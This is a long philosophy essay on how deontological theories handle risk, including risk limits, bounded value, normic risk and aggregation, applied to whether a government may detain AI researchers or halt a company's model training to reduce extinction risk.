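A theory could cap the value of what an act might achieve instead of setting a minimum probability. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) use orthodox expected utility theory to defend absolutism against the charge that it can't cope with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them and the philosopher D. Black with the method mentioned earlier, which keeps the total value of saving lives below the disvalue of killing an innocent person. Each further life saved adds less value than the one before, but saving lives can still justify a small enough risk of killing someone.

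A threshold deontologist can use the same method by setting the limit on the value of saving lives higher than the moral weight against killing. Suppose that the weight against killing one person is 1,000 units and that saving n lives is worth 5,000n / (n + 4,000) units. This invented formula gives a threshold of 1,000 lives when the outcome is certain, and the value of saving lives never reaches 5,000 units.

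| Lives saved if the act works | Value in units | Lowest probability of success that justifies one killing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 3,571 | 28% |
| 1 million | 4,980 | 20.1% |
| 8 billion | Just under 5,000 | 20% |

If averting extinction is worth at most 5,000 units and a killing counts as a loss of 1,000, killing someone to make extinction less likely is permissible only if it lowers the probability by at least 20 percentage points. Lowering it by 0.1 points is worth at most 5 units. Counting trillions of future people would make almost no difference, because no rescue can be worth more than 5,000 units. The theory also gives consistent verdicts when we divide a reduction among many killings. If a hundred killings each lower the probability by 0.1 points, each one gains at most 5 units for a loss of 1,000, and together they gain at most 500 for a loss of 100,000,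 so the theory forbids them either way.

#### What the ceiling costs

Diminishing value is a much less natural idea for people's lives than for cake, where a tenth slice is worth less to you than the first. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether saving one person's life should count for less because you have already saved two others.

Bounded value also leads to extreme caution. The formula above assigns 4,980 units to saving a million people for certain, but only 4,950 to a 99% chance of saving all eight billion. It therefore implies that we should save the million, which is the kind of timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe. The formula also conflicts with the argument from each person's chance of survival. It assigns almost 1,000 times as much value to saving a million randomly chosen people as to the shift in the killing variant, although the shift improves each person's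 chance eight times as much.

A ceiling of 5,000 also makes the threshold very strict when success is certain. The government could kill four people to save the whole of humanity, but not five. If 1,000 years in jail are as bad as 20 deaths, the detention amounts to 20,000 units, so it would be wrong even if it were certain to prevent extinction.

Raising the ceiling helps only up to a point. To forbid killing one person for a shift of 0.1 points, the ceiling has to stay below a million units, and then the government may not kill 1,000 people even if this is certain to save all eight billion. The only way to avoid this is to require less to justify each further killing than the one before, which would give later victims less protection.

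Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, shows that dividing up acts can cause problems here too. If the value of curing headaches has a ceiling, and we judge every donation separately, giving $1,000 to a headache charity in instalments does more good than giving it all at once, even though it cures the same number of headaches. If earlier cures always count toward the ceiling, every headache anyone has ever cured may reduce the value of curing one today.

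The same thing happens with killings. Under the formula above, killing four people to save 4,000 is wrong, because saving 4,000 people is worth only 2,500 units. But four killings that each save 1,000 people are all permissible if we judge them one at a time. Lee-Stronach looks for a principled way to decide when to judge acts together, and considers Lazar's suggestion that it matters whether the acts benefit the same people.

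### Normic risk

Besides probability, Smith uses a second measure of risk, normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be. An outcome is abnormal in his sense if it would need a special explanation. Most people would drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, despite the tiny chance of killing someone on the way. But they would not enter an innocent person in a lottery that kills the holder of one marked ticket, even if it had so many tickets that it was less likely to kill than the drive. A fatal accident on a short, familiar drive would need an explanation, such as a sudden brake failure. Drawing the marked ticket would not, because it is as normal a result as any other.

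Dividing an outcome into smaller parts reduces probability but not normic risk. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a visitor who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine facility and has an 80% chance of catching a disease. The chance of catching it in any particular second is about 0.02%, so a probability floor might let the visitor ignore each of the 3,600 seconds. But an infection in one particular second would need no more explanation than an infection at some point during the hour. In Smith's terms, "either X or Y" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two.

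Smith proposes using normic risk to decide which outcomes we may ignore, and probability to weigh the rest. This approach handles far-fetched threats well. If a stranger says he will start a nuclear war unless you give him your wallet, you may ignore him however many lives he claims are at stake, because his threat would need a great deal of explanation if it were true.

The proposal's implications for AI are less clear. People who expect developers to lose control of powerful systems may think extinction would need no special explanation. Others may think it could happen only if several safeguards failed in surprising ways. We would also have to ask whether it would be abnormal for the detention to prevent extinction. If the pause gave other researchers time to finish promising safety work, its success would be fairly normal. If it worked only because one of the jailed researchers was about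 to make a fatal mistake that nobody else would have made, its success would need more explanation.

Suppose that the detention is like a lottery, with 1,000 equally normal possible futures, and that it saves humanity in one of them. A normic floor does not exclude that future, so the future is weighted by its probability, and with an expected-value threshold the detention is permissible. The same would be true if the detention saved humanity in only one future out of a trillion, provided that enough lives were at stake. So a normic floor rules out far-fetched stories but not all tiny probabilities, and someone who objects to fanaticism in general will want a further restriction.

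Smith also acknowledges a problem with risks that add up. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any of them fails. Any one support's failure would be abnormal, but if each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of collapsing. Yet the collapse is no more normal than the failure of the weakest support, so a normic floor might let you ignore the risk and move in. A society that relied on many AI systems, any one of which could bring it down, would be in a similar position.

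### Verdicts on the detention case

The table applies each rule to the detention and the killing variant. The expected-value threshold and the rules with floors also require at least 1,000 expected lives saved for each death, or for every 50 years in jail.

| Rule | Jailing 1,000 researchers | Killing one person | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | Forbids, if the ban on jailing innocent people is absolute | Forbids | No benefit can override an absolute constraint |
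| Expected-value threshold | Permits | Permits | The act saves 8 million expected lives |
| Catastrophe floor of 1% | Permits | Permits | The risk of extinction is 10% |
| Shift floor of 1 point, for single acts | Forbids | Forbids | The shift is 0.1 points |
| Shift floor of 1 point, for a policy of 100 such acts | Permits | Permits | The combined shift is 10 points |
| Bounded value, with a ceiling of 5,000 units | Forbids | Forbids | The shift is worth 5 units, the detention costs 20,000 and the killing costs 1,000 |
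| Normic floor | Depends | Depends | Permits the act only if neither extinction nor the rescue would be too abnormal |

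## When does imposing a risk infringe a right?

In the detention case, the harm is certain and the benefit is uncertain. Building AI often does the opposite, bringing fairly predictable benefits, such as income and useful products, along with some chance of killing people who never agreed to it. Suppose a company is about to train a new AI model, which will raise the probability of human extinction from 9.9% to 10.0%. If training the model infringes people's rights, a government that stops the company is protecting those rights, which may be much easier to justify than jailing innocent people.

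### Every risk, or only certain harm?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule against every act that might kill an innocent person would forbid driving a friend to the airport, since you might hit a pedestrian. A rule against ever risking breaking a promise would be even stricter. Huemer (2010) notes in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that it would make everything you do wrong, since any act might break a promise you have forgotten.

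By contrast, a rule that forbids only acts certain to kill an innocent person would forbid almost nothing, because hardly any act is certain to kill. It would allow you to fire a gun at a stranger, since the gun might jam.

The obvious compromise is a risk limit, the highest permissible probability that an act will wrong someone. Suppose the limit is 10%. An act with a higher chance of killing an innocent person is then wrong however much good it does, but a good enough result can justify an act with a lower chance. Nozick doubted that defenders of rights could justify such a limit. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) explains that these defenders usually think stealing even a penny or a pin violates someone's rights. It is then unclear why they should ignore a small probability of violating a right.

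### The two skiers

Risk limits also have a problem when the risks of separate acts add up. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006; Michael Smith, not the Smith who proposed normic risk) describes two skiers on different slopes, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Suppose you may kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but never someone who is endangering them unknowingly. You don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

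If the limit is 10% and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, you may shoot the first skier and you may shoot the second. But you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 15.4% (1 − 0.92²).

Someone could reply that the limit applies only to single acts, and that shooting both skiers is two acts. But if you could kill both with one bullet, that would be a single act with a 15.4% risk, so the limit would forbid it. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets determines whether shooting them is wrong.

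Another reply is that the first shot uses up most of your allowance, so you must not shoot the second skier. Huemer argues that this would make criminal courts impossible. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was at most 0.01%, a thousandth of the limit, they would almost certainly punish somebody innocent over millions of trials. If each juror had a personal allowance instead, a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger evidence in the next trial than a juror who hadn't.

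#### Counting each person's risk separately

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend risk limits by basing the constraint on what each individual may object to. Each skier faces an 8% risk of being wrongly killed, and no one faces the combined risk of 15.4%. You may therefore shoot both, with one bullet or two. The same reasoning explains why we accept criminal courts, which are bound to punish some innocent people but give each of us only a small chance of being one of them.

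Huemer has two objections. The first, which the encyclopedia also credits to Jackson and Smith's *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016), is that the problem can return when both risks fall on one person. Suppose a judge is 92% sure that a defendant committed one crime and, independently, 92% sure that he committed another. The judge may convict him of either one alone, but convicting him of both would give him a 15.4% chance of at least one undeserved punishment.

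Huemer's other objection is that the rule rewards spreading a risk over more people. A soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more people than it killed.

| Tactic | Risk to each possible innocent victim | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb a building of 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
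| Destroy one of ten cities, picked at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

With a limit of 10%, the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the brother. Tenenbaum (2017) has a similar case without a war in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. If you drive to the shops for new running shoes, your car will release a fast-moving virus. Everyone is immune except one person at any given time, and the virus moves from host to host until it finds and kills that person. Each person's risk is about one in 7 billion, but somebody will almost certainly die, so you surely may not go.

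Extinction is different because everyone would die together. If the company's new model raises everyone's risk by 0.1 percentage points, the chance that it kills anybody through extinction is also 0.1%. A limit of 10%, or even 1%, therefore allows the company to go ahead, whether the limit applies to each person's risk or to the chance that somebody dies. The second kind of limit would forbid the trip to the shops, which will almost certainly kill one person, but allow a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion. Any acceptable rule has to consider how many people might die as well as how likely it is that someone will.

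In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that some of these difficulties are unavoidable for theories that judge each act only by its own possible results and their probabilities, without comparing it to the alternatives. No such theory can do all four of the following: always give a verdict, allow some risks of breaking a constraint, absolutely forbid others, and treat a series of acts like a morally equivalent single act. Theories that compare an act with its alternatives can escape this result, and Lee-Stronach concludes that some forms of absolutism can cope with risk.

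### A reason for one particular limit

Anyone who sets a risk limit also has to explain why it is 10% rather than 5% or 20%. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, argues for 50% in the simplest cases. He relies on stochastic dominance, a way of comparing uncertain options without multiplying probabilities by values. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to meet every standard we might set, and more likely to meet at least one. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the second can pay $2, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose the first.

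In Tarsney's main example, you have a ticket for a big game but may have promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend paint her house. Someone who believes in an absolute duty to keep promises would rank the possible outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

1. You paint the house and keep your promise.
2. You go to the game, and there was no promise.
3. You paint the house, although there was no promise.
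4. You go to the game and break your promise.

Given only the ranking of the outcomes, painting dominates the game only if the chance that you promised is at least 50%. At 50%, painting is equally likely to lead to the first or third outcome, and the game is equally likely to lead to the second or fourth, so painting dominates. At 49%, painting no longer dominates, because it has only a 49% chance of leading to at least the second-best outcome, while the game has a 51% chance.

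For serious wrongs, a 50% limit is far too high. A judge surely may not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that deontologists can add stricter principles, but they would need separate reasons for the stricter numbers. His argument also depends on ranking a kept promise above everything else. If keeping the promise were only as good as painting without having promised, the game would always have some chance of turning out better, so dominance would not rule it out even if you were 99% sure you had promised. Tarsney suggests that enough further uncertainty about the value of both options would make this assumption unnecessary and could also lower the limit.

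His answer to the skiers is to judge each choice separately. You face two choices even if you kill both skiers with one bullet, as long as you could have shot either of them alone. If you can only shoot both or neither, you face one choice, and the limit forbids it. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but he thinks absolutists have to accept something at least as strange, and he shows why with a chain of cases:

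- One person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
- If so, a thousand people may each do this in different places, although it is almost certain that somebody innocent will die.
- One person may then take the same thousand risks over a lifetime, or all at once with a thousand buttons, or with a single button that does the same thing.
- The person may still press the button if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and even if they know who those ten are.

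By the end of the chain, someone is certain to kill ten innocent people in order to save 10,000. An absolutist can't allow this, but a threshold deontologist can. If each killing must save at least 1,000 people, killing ten to save 10,000 is barely permissible. The first 1% risk is also barely permissible if we count it as a hundredth of a killing.

### Weighing a wrong by its probability

Huemer recommends this last way of counting. If a wrong that is sure to happen gives you a reason of some finite weight against an act, a 5% chance of that wrong gives you a reason with 5% of that weight. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as heavily as 1,000 deaths. An 8% chance of killing an innocent skier then counts as heavily as 80 deaths, so you may not shoot one skier to save ten people or both to save twenty. If each skier had only a 0.5% chance of being innocent, you could shoot both. The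 number of bullets makes no difference in either case.

Spector also argues against probability limits, which he describes as the standard approach among nonconsequentialists. He proposes replacing them with "expectational obligation", his counterpart to expected utility. Acts differ in several morally important respects, and each of these can have its own scale of value. Spector thinks it will take further empirical research to work out the shape of the scales. With an approach like his, the case against an act can grow gradually with the risk, instead of changing suddenly between 9.9% and 10.1%.

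But a weight that suits deliberate killing gives odd results for accidents. Suppose a short drive has a one in 10 million chance of killing a pedestrian. With a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the risk counts as a ten-thousandth of a death. If a year in jail is one-fiftieth as bad as death, you may drive only if the trip matters at least as much as avoiding almost two days in jail. At the same ratio, the company's 0.1-point increase counts as eight billion deaths, so the new model would have to save as many lives as there are people on Earth. Most people would give accidental deaths much less weight than deliberate killings, but then risking a death differs from causing one in more than probability.

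Hansson objects to the usual argument for multiplying a harm's probability by its severity, which is that doing so gives the best results in the long run. Suppose compulsory seat belts would reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300. So many accidents happen that about 100 fewer people will die each year. A single, very rare event doesn't average out in this way. Hansson gives nuclear war as an example of a disaster that other decisions can't balance out, and the same is true of extinction.

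### Risk can change the kind of act

Tenenbaum rejects both limits and multiplication. He thinks deontological rules apply to what people intentionally do, and that a change in the risk can change which act they are doing. Killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds of act. He suggests three rules as an example:

- You ought not to kill.
- You may not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
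- You may impose trivial risks to secure small goods.

You might therefore chase a murderer through town at high speed, but not a driver who owes you an apology for cutting you off.

Probability still affects whether imposing a risk is permissible. In one of Tenenbaum's cases, a truck driver with food for a starving town can save time by crossing farmland where children play out of his sight. He may not cross in July, when the children are on holiday and likely to be there, but he should during the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps them away. Tenenbaum nevertheless doubts that "endangering" simply means exceeding a certain probability. He says that he drives badly and shoots even worse, so he might be more likely to kill someone by giving them a lift than by shooting at them from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering them.

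Tenenbaum would say that you may shoot both skiers if you know that both are trying to kill people, and that otherwise the ban on killing protects each of them. If there is an 8% chance that a skier is innocent, you presumably don't know this.

He also accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is permissible on its own. An office worker is allowed to bring a dog to work even though an unknown colleague is allergic, because the colleague would have a reaction only if stuck in a lift with the dog. But if the worker becomes the lift operator and keeps the dog there all day, the small risks add up to a significant one. The small steps in AI development that Vredenburgh describes could together be wrong for the same reason.

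Tenenbaum's rules are closer to how people ordinarily think about risk, but they leave the hardest part to judgement. Two people could both accept the rules even if one thinks a 0.1-point increase in extinction risk is trivial and the other thinks it endangers humanity.

### When is it fair to impose a risk?

Imposing a risk seems to infringe a right in some cases even when no harm results. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim. The gun doesn't go off and the victim never finds out, but the shooter still seems to have infringed the victim's rights. Anyone nearby would have been permitted to use force to stop him, and Smith treats such permission as evidence, though not proof, that an act infringes a right.

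The size of the risk does not seem to explain this. If the shooter picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the risk is one in 600,000, but others may still stop him. Nobody may use force to stop you making toast, although your toaster might start a fire that kills a neighbour. The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, but thinks the infringement is easy to justify. Smith objects that a right must be worth very little if a wish for toast can override it. Smith argues that making toast and playing roulette differ in normic risk, as the drive to the pharmacy and the lottery do.

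Like McCarthy, Hansson starts from a right not to have others expose us to risk and asks what can override it. He rejects the view that a greater benefit to anyone can justify the risk, because it allows some people to exploit others. Requiring a greater benefit to the person at risk would be too strict, since strangers' driving endangers you and does nothing for you. But you gain from being allowed to drive too. Similarly, you may live near a factory whose products you never use, while people elsewhere put up with pollution from a factory whose products you buy. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of risks and benefits. A system could still expose one class to nearly all the danger and leave it only slightly better off than it would be outside society, so he also requires the system to be fair. He concludes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable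 social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

### Does the company infringe everyone's rights?

The company's new model raises each person's risk of death by one in 1,000. Smith borrows a case from McCarthy in which a man secretly dumps a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with his neighbour, giving the neighbour a one in 1,000 chance of harmful exposure. If this infringes the neighbour's rights, as it seems to, then the company appears to infringe the rights of eight billion people. The model's benefits might justify the infringement, but they would not show that no rights were infringed.

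To meet Hansson's condition, the company would have to show that the people it endangers are better off overall and receive a fair share of the gains, not just that the total benefit is large. On the earlier comparison between jail and death, a 0.1-percentage-point increase in the risk of death is as bad as about 18 days in jail. AI could be worth far more than avoiding those 18 days to someone whose illness it helps to cure, and far less to a healthy person who can't afford to use it. The company's owners would bear the same risk as everyone else while receiving much more of the profit.

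A risk doesn't infringe people's rights merely because they haven't consented to it. Hansson points out that if everyone could veto every risk, you could stop your neighbours from driving and they could stop you from heating your house with coal. It also doesn't matter whether anyone could measure the increase in risk. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer in a group of 1,000 people from 10.0% to 10.5%. Five more people have cancer, even though statisticians can't distinguish the extra cases from chance.

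Lawyers might make the same complaint under human rights treaties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the right to life as the natural starting point for a legal analysis of AI's threat to human existence, since people need to be alive to enjoy any other right. The treaties bind governments, so lawyers would probably argue that a government had failed to regulate the company.

AI companies can't easily claim that they don't know about the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. That figure doesn't measure how much of the risk any one company adds.

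A company might also say that others would build the same model anyway. According to the same paper, Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race to build superintelligent AI because he believed it would happen without him. If that is true of our company, its decision might not change the probability of extinction. Hansson leaves open whether risking something means making it more likely or helping to cause it. In the toast case, Smith counts the chance that someone will die as a result of the act. On that view, the company imposes a risk even if a rival would have imposed the same one, though in that case stopping only the company would not make anyone safer.

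### Stopping the company or harming a bystander

Suppose that no rival would take the company's place and that the risk is unfair by Hansson's standard. A government that halts the training lowers the probability of extinction from 10.0% to 9.9%, the same shift as in the detention case. Halting the training is much easier to justify than detaining the researchers, because nobody has a right to impose an unjustified risk on others. A shift floor of 1 percentage point would rule out the detention, because a reduction of 0.1 points would be too small to override the researchers' rights. The floor would not stop the government from halting the training, which overrides no one's rights.

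The company would lose money and time, whereas an innocent bystander would lose liberty or life. It also seems fair that the people who create a danger should bear the burden of removing it, since anyone else could reasonably object to giving something up because of a risk that others chose to take.

If the government couldn't halt the training and could only jail the company's researchers, the researchers would be more like the skiers than like bystanders. Some might know that they are taking an unjustified risk with other people's lives. Others might believe that their work makes AI safer, like a skier who doesn't know he is about to start an avalanche. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid killing the unwitting skier, but Huemer notes that many absolutists would disagree. So even a blameless researcher might have less protection than a bystander. Still, if 1,000 researchers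 contribute equally to the 0.1 percentage points, each adds only one in a million to anyone's risk of death. Adding a risk that small could justify moving a researcher to other work much more easily than it could justify a year in jail.

The comparison with Russian roulette also has limits. The shooter is about to fire, anyone watching can see what he is doing, and taking his gun away makes the victim safer. With AI, the government and the company may disagree about how large the risk is, or even whether halting training would reduce it. Private violence would be especially hard to defend, because courts and legislatures can hear both sides and order a halt without injuring anyone.

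## Do future people and small gains to billions count towards the threshold?

The detention saves eight million lives in expectation only if we add up a small gain for each of eight billion people. The larger totals also include people who will never exist if humanity dies out. A deontologist could agree that extinction would be a terrible loss and still deny that gains of either kind can override a researcher's right not to be jailed.

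### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill think that even people who reject consequentialism should give priority to the far future. Their stakes-sensitivity argument has two premises:

- We ought to choose one of the best available options when a vast amount of good is at stake, no serious constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is fairly small.
- The most important decisions that people face today meet these three conditions.

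So we ought to choose one of the best options in those decisions. Greaves and MacAskill give a separate argument that the best options are those with the best effects on the far future, mainly because so many people could live then.

They support the first premise with examples of emergencies. In wartime, people plausibly lose their usual permission to buy luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious risks to their lives. They support the second premise with decisions such as which charity to support or which career to choose. Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to their paper, gives the examples of donating to prevent pandemics and to guide the development of advanced AI.

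Greaves and MacAskill's first premise applies only when there are "no serious side-constraints". A donor who moves money from one charity to another meets this condition because doing so infringes nobody's rights, but a government that jails 1,000 innocent researchers does not. Greaves and MacAskill also allow that some acts, perhaps including torture, are wrong however much is at stake. An absolutist could therefore accept their whole argument and still refuse to jail the researchers.

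To justify the detention, we need the further premise that enough good can override even a serious constraint. Threshold deontologists go further than Greaves and MacAskill's argument does, since they think that any constraint gives way when enough is at stake, but they can still disagree about which goods count. Someone might think that the chance of creating trillions of happy lives is a good reason to prefer one charity to another, but could not justify jailing an innocent person. Brennan's account treats headaches in this way.

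Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view would justify atrocities. In a footnote, they ask whether the French Revolution's long-term effects, if good, would justify the guillotine. They answer that something close to absolutism is more plausible for such serious constraints, or at least that overriding them takes more than "mere ex ante goodness", which is goodness judged by an act's prospects before its outcome is known. Expected lives measure this kind of goodness, so anyone who gives this answer should reject an expected-value threshold. Greaves and MacAskill add that another option will almost always do a similar amount of good without breaking the constraint. This is plausible for AI too, since a government could pay researchers to stop work instead of jailing them. But this reply doesn't help with the detention case, which assumes that no milder measure would work as well.

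### People who would otherwise never exist

If humanity dies out this century, nobody will be born in 2300. It is hard to say whom this would wrong, because the people who might have been born then would never exist.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen bases an objection to Greaves and MacAskill on a related puzzle, the non-identity problem. Many choices affect who will exist as well as how well their lives go, so the people who come to exist are no worse off than they would otherwise have been. In his main example, Hiroko has an infection, and any child she conceives now will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be sighted. Mogensen assumes for the sake of the example that blindness makes a life go less well. He accepts that it would be better for Hiroko to wait but doubts that she has to.

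He compares her choice with two others. If Hiroko could have only a blind child or no child, she may have the blind child. If she could have only a sighted child or no child, she may have none. Why, then, may she not choose a blind child over a sighted one?

This is not a proof, because permissions aren't always transitive. You may risk your life to save a stranger instead of keeping a promise to meet a friend for lunch, and you may play video games instead of risking your life. But you may not play video games instead of keeping the promise. Mogensen aims to shift the burden of proof to people who think Hiroko must wait.

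Far less is at stake in Hiroko's choice than in the far future. Mogensen replies that Hiroko could face the same choice repeatedly. If she may refuse to wait each time, she may refuse any number of times, even though the total loss of well-being can grow without limit.

Mogensen explains how so much value could fail to create an obligation by using a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. A reason can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong, or it can require an act that would otherwise be optional. The chance to save a stranger at great risk to yourself justifies breaking a promise to meet someone for lunch, but it doesn't require you to give up even your video games. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, happy future lives give us reasons that can justify an act but never require it. A couple may have a happy child even if this burdens their existing children, but they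 don't have to. Mogensen also describes a version of the view on which we can have a duty not to create miserable lives.

This view protects the researchers less than it may seem to. It implies that the government has no duty to jail them for the sake of happy future lives, but not that jailing them would be wrong. A reason that can justify otherwise wrong acts might also justify the detention. A deontologist could say that future lives justify burdens on a family but not infringements of serious rights. That further claim about rights doesn't follow from the non-identity problem.

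Greaves and MacAskill think the whole objection proves too much. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and any policy against it will change which people are born. If we had no duties to such people, it would be hard to explain why governments ought to take significant action. Someone who accepts the Non-Requiring View can appeal to the harm to people alive now, and to lives so bad that we have a duty to prevent them, but this seems to explain only part of the duty to act on climate change.

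#### What is left of the case against extinction

Thornley notes that if we care about improving people's lives but not about creating new good ones, the absence of future people is not such a loss. But extinction could still kill the eight billion people already alive, who have every reason to object. With an expected-value threshold of 1,000 to 1, counting only those people is more than enough to permit the killing variant.

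The timing of extinction matters more. If it came in the 2090s, most of its victims would be people born after the detention. Jailing 1,000 researchers now would slightly change when many people meet and have children, and over several decades it could change who is born. The people the detention saved would then be different from those who would otherwise have died, much as Hiroko's two possible children are different people. On the Non-Requiring View, saving them could justify the detention but not require it.

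#### Rights for people who are not yet born

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us. He imagines us spending resources on trivial benefits for ourselves instead of on protecting people 2,000 years from now from climate change. Even if a generation in between solves the problem and nobody suffers, he thinks we will have wronged those distant people by ignoring their claims when we chose. They don't exist yet, but the dead don't exist either, and we can still respect a dead person's wishes for that person's sake.

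Floris calls the people of the distant future "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. He thinks expected persons have a lower moral status than actual persons, so their rights are less stringent than ours, other things being equal. But he thinks some of their rights can still override some of ours. He concludes that protecting the far future is a key moral priority, but not that it matters more than anything else.

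His climate example involves people who will exist and whom we might leave with a damaged planet. A right to decent conditions if you exist is not a right to be created, so it is less clear that extinction would violate their rights. Basing their rights on their probability of existing is also odd, because as extinction became more likely, they would become less likely to exist and could lose their rights just when humanity was in the greatest danger.

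If expected persons do have a right that extinction would violate, giving it less weight makes little difference when the rights are added together. Even if each counted for a hundredth of a living person's right, the rights of 100 trillion expected persons would count for as much as those of a trillion living people. To prevent this total from outweighing the researchers' rights, a deontologist has to question whether the rights should be added together at all.

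### Many small gains against one large loss

Mogensen discusses a well-known example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we ought to free him at once, no matter how many viewers are watching.

Mogensen argues in small steps that enough people's annoyance can be as bad as Jones's pain. It would be better to spare a large number of people pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones. It would be better still to spare an even larger number slightly milder pain, and so on until we reach the annoyance of missing a match. If each step is an improvement, then for some number of viewers it would be better to leave Jones where he is. Mogensen concludes that we sometimes ought to reject the better outcome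 however much good is at stake. He is arguing against an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's principle, according to which constraints and options tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high.

Nearly all philosophers would sometimes add up different people's losses, since it seems right to save 100 people rather than one. Supporters of limited aggregation add up some losses but not others. Lazar explains in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that we ought to save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches, but that we ought to let one person die if doing so saves enough people from losing their legs.

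He draws the line with a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, under which a smaller loss counts against a larger one unless the person facing it would have a duty to accept it to spare someone else the larger one. You would have a duty to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so you can't complain if a doctor saves the stranger instead of treating you. The same is true of everyone else with a headache, so no number of headaches counts against the stranger's life. You would not have a duty to give up your legs to save the stranger, so that loss does count.

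#### Lisa's and Sarah's choices

In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) uses two cases to show that anti-aggregative views conflict with Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism. In the first, Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Supporters of limited aggregation would tell her to save the life, but someone who adds up all benefits across time would prefer the foundation.

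In the second, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would certainly help about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does research on AI. Giving to the institute has a very small chance of greatly benefiting an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen thinks that a near-certain benefit gives someone a much stronger claim than a tiny chance of a similar benefit, so the most plausible views of this kind would favour the households.

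He thinks efforts to prevent extinction combine both problems. Coming into existence may be a benefit, but plausibly a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty, and any single effort will probably fail. Each person who might be born gains even less than the 0.1 points in the detention case, because most possible people will never be born even if humanity survives. A supporter of limited aggregation would therefore leave out their claims first.

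Greaves and MacAskill answer that small chances of benefit often do create duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, for example, could only slightly improve any other person's prospects. Heikkinen replies that supporters of limited aggregation can accept this, because they think small benefits matter except when they compete with a much stronger claim. You may have a duty to vote, but not if you would have to leave someone to die on the way to the polling station. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people.

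Mogensen has a better objection. Suppose we can either treat one dying patient or vaccinate everyone and save billions. We aren't required to treat the patient merely because each vaccinated person gains only a small chance of survival. Heikkinen accepts this, and follows the philosopher Johann Frick in treating the strongest individual claim as only one of the things that matter. He therefore allows an exception when one option would do overwhelmingly more good, and assumes that Sarah's donation to AI research would do more expected good than her other option, but not overwhelmingly more. In the detention case the difference is overwhelming, since eight million expected lives are 400,000 times the harm to the researchers, counted earlier as equivalent to 20 deaths. Heikkinen's argument therefore might not rule out the detention.

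### The detention judged beforehand

We can judge a risky act ex ante, by how it changes each person's prospects, or ex post, by how people fare once the risk has played out. Heikkinen adapts an argument by Frick for judging ex ante. Suppose a million children will die unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first fails in 1% of children, and nobody can tell which. The second will kill 10,000 children who carry a known gene and protect the rest. Ten thousand children die either way, so judging only ex post gives us no reason to prefer the first vaccine. But it seems clear that we should choose it, because with the second, 10,000 identifiable children face certain death.

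If we judge the detention beforehand, it raises everyone's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. On the earlier comparison between jail and death, this is worth as much to each person as avoiding 18 days in jail, while each researcher loses a year. If we may only compare people one at a time, the detention is clearly wrong, because no one gains nearly as much as a researcher loses.

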